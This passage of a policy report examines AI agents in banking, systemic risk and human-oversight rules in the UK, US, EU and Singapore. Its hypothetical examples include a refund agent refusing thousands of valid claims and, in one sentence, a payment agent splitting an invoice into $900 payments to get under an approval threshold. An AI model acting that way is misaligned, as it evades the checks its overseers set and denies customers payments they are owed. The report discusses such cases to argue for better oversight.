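A changed model can be harder to deal with than one that stops. Suppose the company updates its model overnight, and the new version wrongly flags 2% of international payments as suspicious. A bank that sends 10,000 such payments a day would hold 200 of them. Its reviewers would probably notice the many similar alerts by mid-morning, and could go back to the old version if the contract allows it. But they would not know that 11 other banks had the same fault. All twelve teams might spend hours looking for the fault in their own software, although one phone call could have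 spared most of them that search.

Reviewers would have almost no chance of noticing a small change in judgement. Suppose each bank receives 2,000 loan applications a month and normally approves 1,000. After the update, the model becomes slightly more cautious and each bank approves 970. At a single bank, chance alone would produce a fall that large about one month in eleven, and every refusal might look reasonable. Across the 12 banks, approvals would fall by 360, which would almost never happen by chance if nothing else had changed. An authority with all 12 sets of figures could therefore see a problem that no single bank would be likely to notice.

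A technical failure can also turn into a financial one. In the same speech, the Single Resolution Board's chair described a bank that is losing money to withdrawals while a computer failure has made its data unreliable. Authorities might be unable to tell whether the bank was failing. They could let its position get worse by waiting for better data, or close a healthy bank by acting too soon.

### Whether safer banks make a safer system

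The FSB's view that careful institutions make a safer system is stronger than these examples might suggest. Every run or market crash is made up of decisions at individual firms, and limits at those firms can reduce their combined effect. Suppose each lender's agent could cut its lending to another bank by at most 25% a day without a person's approval. If no reviewer approved a larger cut on the first day, Northern would lose $750 million of funding instead of $3 billion, and could pay that from its cash without selling any bonds. The limit would work even though no reviewer could see what the other lenders were doing.

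But a lender has little reason to adopt such a limit alone. If the report were true, the cautious lender would still have $75 million at risk after the others had left. Ross and colleagues describe a similar problem with the choice of model, since each firm wants the most capable one available even if the market would be safer with more variety. A voluntary menu of practices cannot easily solve this, because each institution is meant to manage risk according to its own risk appetite.

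Good practice at each bank can even spread a problem more widely. Suppose there are four AI providers, and the 30 banks are split evenly among them, each using only one. One provider's failure would stop the agents at seven or eight banks. If every bank sensibly spread its work evenly across all four, the same failure would stop a quarter of the agents at all 30. The second arrangement is probably better if banks can cope with losing a quarter of their agents, but much worse if those agents handle something essential, such as payments. A bank following practice 12 would look at its own concentration and could not tell from that which situation the system was in.

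The opposing view is that managing risks across the financial system requires data and powers that no single bank has. The data would include which models each bank uses for which tasks, which companies the model providers depend on, and which alternatives banks plan to use if a provider fails. Banks have good reasons not to give this information to competitors, but a public authority can collect it in confidence. Competition law may also prevent banks from agreeing on how their agents should lend.

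Some of the necessary powers already exist. After the "flash crash" of 2010, when computerised trading helped to briefly wipe nearly $1 trillion off the value of American shares, US exchanges began pausing trading in individual shares whose prices move too sharply. A pause works whichever firm's program is selling, even if nobody knows why. A central bank can lend to a healthy bank that is short of cash, as Northern was. Laws in the European Union and the United Kingdom also let authorities oversee critical technology providers directly.

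The remedies that worked best in the simulations by Fu and colleagues also involved more than one institution. When depositors could form a coalition whose members promised not to withdraw, bank failures fell from 77% to 26% of simulation runs. When the borrower could ask its lenders to sign an agreement to wait without compensation, defaults fell from 83% to 37%. Paying lenders to stay helped less, partly because the promised payments added to the borrower's debt. Promises had to come before others began to leave. Northern's reviewers could not arrange such an agreement by themselves in a morning, but a central bank might if it had prepared one in advance.

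The evidence therefore supports following the FSB's advice to make shocks smaller, but not relying on it to prevent them. The FSB seems to agree. John Schindler, its secretary general, warned a week after the final report came out that a weakness in one provider or widely used model could affect institutions in several countries. The FSB has said it will keep monitoring AI and update the practices as necessary.

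Supervisors can start with information that banks already produce. The European Central Bank told eurozone banks to submit plans by 31 October for dealing with the threats from new AI models, according to PYMNTS's *FSB Warns Frontier AI Could Threaten Global Financial Stability*. A bank learns about its own weaknesses by writing such a plan, and a supervisor who reads all the plans could also find that a dozen banks have named the same backup provider.

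## How voluntary advice becomes a demand on banks

A bank will normally answer its supervisor's questions, even on subjects no law mentions, because the supervisor can fine the bank or block its plans to expand. FSB advice can therefore affect a bank that never chose to follow it.

### From advice to enforcement

The FSB's earlier work on bankers' pay shows that its advice can become law. In September 2009 it published standards under which banks would defer 40% to 60% of senior staff's bonuses for at least three years. The European Union wrote a similar minimum into law the next year, while US regulators issued guidance that left more to each bank's judgement.

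The pay standards had political backing that the AI practices lack. FSB members have committed to implement international financial standards and to undergo peer reviews, in which officials from other countries check their progress. The FSB does not call its AI practices a standard, so a government that ignores them does not break this commitment.

The advice is more likely to become a demand through examinations. An examiner might ask how a bank decides when an agent must stop for approval. If the bank has no answer, the examiner may conclude that it cannot control its operational risks, as banking law in most countries already requires it to do. The examiner can then use that existing duty, rather than any FSB rule, as the legal basis for recording a weakness, setting a deadline for fixing it, and recommending a penalty if the bank does nothing.

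Suppose the invented bank sets no approval triggers and its refund agent refuses 3,000 valid claims. A supervisor could not fine the bank for ignoring the FSB, but it could use the October report as evidence of what a careful bank would have known to do. The bank would then find it harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen the problem. Its position would be much stronger if it had considered triggers, chosen another safeguard for good reasons, and written those reasons down.

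One aim of the practices, Orrick noted, is to encourage supervisors in different countries to share information. If an examiner in Singapore finds a question that exposes weak oversight, one in London can use it the next week without waiting for new legislation.

It can be hard to tell whether the FSB influenced national regulators or they influenced it. According to Skadden, the practices bring together expectations that were already emerging among major regulators. A national rule that resembles the FSB's text may therefore predate it or come from the same officials.

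### Securities and insurance regulators

Other international bodies can extend the advice to firms that banking supervisors do not cover. Members of IOSCO, the international organisation of securities regulators, oversee more than 95% of the world's securities markets. IOSCO addressed its 2021 guidance on AI to regulators, unlike the FSB's practices, which are addressed to firms. The guidance suggested that regulators require firms to make designated senior managers responsible for overseeing AI, and to test and monitor their systems continuously. It is not binding, but a regulator can turn it into a rule for brokers and fund managers.

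IOSCO returned to the subject in March 2025 with a report on AI in capital markets. The report listed interactions between people and AI among the main risks, alongside malicious use, faulty models and data, and dependence on outside providers. IOSCO planned a second phase that might produce tools or recommendations for its members. In July 2025, the International Association of Insurance Supervisors instead explained how its existing principles apply to AI. This may have more effect than new principles would, because the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank already assess countries against the existing ones.

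### What regulators have done since October 2026

On 19 October, four days after the FSB's final report, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published *AI in financial services* (2026), which gives examples of good practice and areas for improvement. It draws on the FCA's supervisory work, contact with industry and AI testing programmes. On 24 November the FCA added a page for firms and technology companies, *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). In the United States, the OCC gave its examiners their new AI framework the same month.

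The FCA's examples have a clearer origin than the FSB's report, although the dates suggest a link between the two. In January a committee of British MPs recommended that the FCA publish practical guidance by the end of 2026. A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* predicted a "good and poor practice" publication months before it appeared. The FCA is a member of the FSB and probably knew what the October report would contain, so the two texts may have influenced each other.

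Lawyers expect tougher supervision to follow. In LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026), the law firm Latham & Watkins advises firms to compare each use of AI with the FCA's examples and prepare evidence, because scrutiny will increase. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reported lawyers' warnings of enforcement over failings that the FCA had detected at more than 200 companies. These predictions come from people who sell compliance advice. Supervisors seem very likely to ask more questions, but fines are less certain because a supervisor usually has to prove that a firm broke an existing rule.

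### United Kingdom

The FCA told MPs that it does not intend to "introduce prescriptive AI rules", according to the law firm BCLP. The FCA relies instead on duties that already bind firms. Addleshaw Goddard, another law firm, lists several that regulators consider broad enough to cover AI, including the rules on outsourcing, operational resilience and model risk management.

The most important of these for customers is the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm and to support customers in pursuing their financial goals. The October examples focus on this duty and vulnerable customers, on governance and accountability, and on operational resilience. They do not create a general requirement for a person to approve an AI system's decisions. But a bank could breach the Consumer Duty if its agent repeatedly refuses valid claims, and weak oversight would help explain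 the breach.

The November page deals with agents directly. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) reports that firms should be able to show that they understand how much autonomy an agent has, what risks it creates, and which controls would manage those risks in real time and under stress. Checking a weekly sample would not meet the real-time expectation for an agent that moves money. *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (O’Hanlon, 2026) adds that the FCA wants clear limits on agents to protect consumers.

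The FCA also considers that customers may use their own agents to deal with a bank, a problem that the bank's own approval triggers would not solve. Even a bank that supervised its own agents perfectly could make a wrong payment because a customer's agent misunderstood the customer's instructions. According to Albu, firms should work out how to tell when they are dealing with an agent and what the customer has allowed it to do, and consider whether to accept its payment instructions at all.

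British law holds individuals responsible as well as firms. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, each senior manager at a bank has a written statement of responsibilities. When the bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, regulators can fine or ban that manager only if they prove that he or she failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it.

In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system supplied by another company, and many of them could not use their accounts. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, later fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620 for not making sure the bank obtained enough assurance that the supplier was ready. An executive who accepts an AI company's word that its agent is safe could face a similar case.

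It is hard to decide which executive that would be. Regulators have declined to create a dedicated senior role for AI, and Addleshaw Goddard expects attention in many firms to fall on the chief operations function, which normally runs the technology. But a lending agent can fail because of a bad credit policy, which the operations chief does not set. BCLP lawyer David Rundle (2026) complains that the FCA's October findings do little to clarify what it expects. The FCA could answer much of this criticism with one worked example of an agent whose work spans two managers' responsibilities.

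The Mills Review, an FCA-commissioned report on AI in retail finance, left the Consumer Duty and the senior managers' regime unchanged. But it recognised that both will come under growing pressure as AI moves from helping people to acting for them, according to Freshfields (2026). A "reasonable step" is harder to define when a supplier changes a system's model every few weeks than when a manager approves one system a year.

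### United States

US banks have no general legal duty to put a person in charge of each AI decision. They must operate safely and soundly and obey consumer law, and examiners judge whether their controls are good enough. In 2021 the main banking regulators adopted rules confirming that supervisory guidance does not have the force of law. An examiner who finds a poorly supervised AI agent must therefore cite an unsafe practice or a broken law.

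For years, banks' most detailed guidance on how to test and control their models was a 2011 document on model risk. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with guidance that excludes generative and agentic AI, which the agencies consider novel and changing quickly. The new guidance still covers older kinds of AI, so if a lending agent uses a conventional credit-scoring model, it covers the model but not the agent that decides what to do with the score.

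The OCC's November framework partly fills this gap because it covers agents. But it is a framework for examiners, not a rule, and the OCC supervises only national banks and federal savings associations. Federal Reserve examiners could ask the banks they examine different questions about an identical agent.

Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, wants low-risk AI to be regulated more lightly. In a July speech reported in *Bowman* (Campbell, 2026), she described working with regulators around the world to emphasise innovation in banking. She also chairs the FSB committee that produced the AI practices, so the official best placed to bring them into US supervision is wary of adding to banks' burdens.

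Her case is sound for an assistant that searches product manuals, because reviewing it takes examiners' time away from agents that move money. But a bank can rate an agent too low, as could easily have happened with the document-sorting agent. Lighter supervision would work better if examiners checked a few of the low ratings.

### European Union

The EU is the only one of the four with a binding human-oversight duty specific to AI. Its AI Act sorts uses by risk, and the European Commission's official guide, *AI Act*, gives credit scoring that could deny someone a loan as an example of high risk. The developer of a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it. A bank that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and they must be able to override its output or stop it.

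The Act does not require a person to approve every loan. It requires two people to confirm a result only for certain systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. A bank could probably comply by having trained staff monitor a credit-scoring system, as long as they could intervene in practice.

The duty also does not cover everything a bank might want an agent to do. The credit-scoring category applies only to individual people, so it excludes loans to companies, and it excludes systems that detect financial fraud. An agent that blocks a hotel's card payments on suspicion of fraud would therefore probably not count as high risk. The Act has no separate category for agents, since its duties depend mainly on what a system is for.

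High-risk uses such as credit scoring were due to come under the rules on 2 August 2026, but amendments known as the Digital Omnibus delayed this by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that the Council, which represents member states' governments, gave final approval at the end of June. Systems in use before the new date generally come under the high-risk rules only if their design later changes significantly. A bank therefore has some reason to launch a lending agent before then, though frequent updates to the agent's model might bring it under the rules.

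The delay was partly due to a lack of technical standards. A company that follows an official EU standard is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. The European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), which its research service updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still working on the rest.

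Banks welcomed the extra time, according to *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (Clancy, 2026), but from August they still had to tell customers when they were using a chatbot. European customers therefore get this warning by law, while the FSB's practices leave it partly to each institution's judgement.

National authorities will enforce the high-risk rules. For banks, the enforcer will normally be the financial supervisor. The maximum fine for breaking the rules is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a bank with a turnover of €20 billion, that would be €600 million.

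### Singapore

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) proposed guidelines on AI risk management in November 2025 and took comments until 31 January 2026. It proposed a 12-month transition after the final version, so institutions would not have to meet the guidelines in full before 2027.

The proposal covers all financial institutions and names both AI agents and generative AI. Institutions would keep an inventory of their AI and assess each use by its potential impact, its complexity and how heavily they rely on it. They would then apply controls, including human oversight, in proportion to that assessment. Much of this resembles the FSB's practices, which appeared in draft seven months later. An MAS official led the FSB's work on them, so some of the ideas may have come from Singapore.

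Breaking a MAS guideline is not an offence, but MAS considers how well an institution follows its guidelines when it assesses that institution's risk. A poor assessment can bring closer supervision, so institutions are under pressure to follow the guidelines even though they are not law.

| Jurisdiction | Must people oversee the AI? | Which uses? | Who enforces it? | What about agents? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
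| United Kingdom | No general AI duty, but firms must prevent foreseeable harm to customers | Regulated services, with the strongest duties towards retail customers | FCA and Prudential Regulation Authority | The FCA expects firms to understand an agent's autonomy and control it in real time |
| United States | No general duty; examiners judge what the risk requires | Any banking activity | OCC, Federal Reserve and Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation | The model-risk guidance excludes them; the OCC's framework includes them |
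| European Union | Yes, from 2 December 2027 | High-risk uses, including credit scoring of individuals | National authorities, normally the financial supervisor | No separate category; duties depend on the use |
| Singapore | Expected under proposed guidelines, which are not law | All AI, with stricter controls for more material uses | MAS, through supervision | The proposal names them |

### One lending agent in four places

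Suppose an international bank uses the same agent in all four places at the end of 2026. The agent reads applicants' payslips, obtains a credit score, and approves or refuses personal loans of up to $20,000 without a reviewer. Maria earns $3,000 every four weeks, or $39,000 a year. The agent treats her payslip as monthly, calculates an annual income of $36,000, and refuses the loan because the bank requires at least $38,000.

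In the United Kingdom, the bank may let the agent decide without a person, but data protection law lets Maria ask for a person to reconsider a significant decision that a machine made alone. If the agent makes the same mistake with everyone paid every four weeks, the FCA could treat it as foreseeable harm. The responsible senior manager would then want evidence that staff had tested the agent on different kinds of payslip.

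An American lender has to give Maria its main reasons for the refusal, or tell her that she can ask for them. "Insufficient income" might be enough for her to spot the mistake, but federal lending law gives her no general right to have a person review the decision. If the lender is a national bank, an OCC examiner could ask why the bank thought refusals needed no approval.

Even before the AI Act applies to Maria's case, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that a machine makes alone if they significantly affect someone. A bank can use such decisions in some cases, such as with her explicit consent, but it must then let her obtain human intervention and contest the result. In 2023 the EU's highest court held that producing a credit score can itself count as such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it. The restriction may therefore still apply if a human reviewer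 simply accepts every score.

From December 2027, the AI Act's duty would also apply to the agent's credit scoring, unless the bank had launched the agent before then and left its design largely unchanged. Maria's right to intervention helps only if she uses it after a refusal, while the oversight duty is meant to protect applicants who never complain.

In Singapore, the bank would probably have to rate the agent as highly material under the proposed guidelines, since lending is central to the bank's business. MAS could criticise the bank for letting the agent refuse loans on its own. The guidelines would not give Maria a right to appeal, so her protection would depend largely on how well the bank had prepared for supervision.

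The bank could build four versions of the agent, but it would be simpler to let one agent approve loans alone and send every refusal to a person. If the bank receives 1,000 applications a day and the agent recommends refusing 300, spending ten minutes on each refusal would take 50 hours a day and require about seven reviewers. This design would not guarantee compliance anywhere, because the agent could still lend to people who cannot afford to repay. A reviewer would catch the problem with Maria's payslip if they looked at the dates on it.

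### Flexible principles or binding rules

Banks' trade associations want regulators to keep to principles, as GFMA told the FSB. A principle such as "supervise riskier agents more closely" needs no amendment when agents improve. The European experience supports part of the associations' argument. EU legislators set a date for the AI Act's detailed duties before the standards existed, then had to postpone it. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the 2026 changes only delayed the problem.

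Detailed rules can also lock in the wrong safeguard. A law that required a person to approve every payment above $10,000 would not have stopped the agent that split an invoice into payments of $900. A bank could change its own trigger for human approval in an afternoon, while a legislature might take two years to amend the law.

But flexibility has drawbacks for banks too. In a note published by LawFuel, Latham & Watkins acknowledges that firms welcomed the FCA's refusal to write AI rules but struggled to understand how existing rules applied to AI. A small bank without a large legal department may find a short, clear rule cheaper to follow than a principle it has to interpret.

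MPs on the Treasury Committee made the strongest official case against relying on the UK's existing approach. In January they called it "wait-and-see", as Ropes & Gray reported, and concluded that the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury were doing too little, which could seriously harm customers and the wider financial system. The FCA's October and November publications address some of that criticism, but they explain existing duties without adding new ones.

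The MPs' concern matters because existing duties tend to be enforced only after something goes wrong. Suppose a bank can save $1 million a year by cutting its reviewers, but doing so adds a 2% yearly chance of a failure that costs customers $100 million. Customers' expected loss rises by $2 million a year. If the bank expects to pay only 40% of any loss through compensation and fines, its own expected cost is $800,000, so cutting the reviewers is profitable. The weak oversight would also go unpunished in most years, because no failure would occur.

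Examiners can change this calculation without a new law if they inspect AI agents before the agents fail and make banks fix the problems they find. That requires enough examiners who understand agents, and governments that want them to insist on repairs. A binding duty is harder for a new government or a busy supervisor to neglect than voluntary advice.

A bank with a duty to have human oversight could still provide very little of it. It could hire a reviewer, give her 2,000 decisions a day and record that a person had approved each one. The AI Act requires overseers to have competence and authority, which is better than requiring only a signature, but it does not specify how many mistakes they should catch.

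Binding rules are therefore easier to justify if they are narrow. Legislators could identify a few decisions that can seriously harm a person, such as refusing a loan or closing an account, and require banks to prove that their oversight of those decisions works. A bank might do this by planting mistakes and reporting how many its reviewers caught. It could still choose its own software, triggers and staffing, where the industry's case for flexibility is most convincing.
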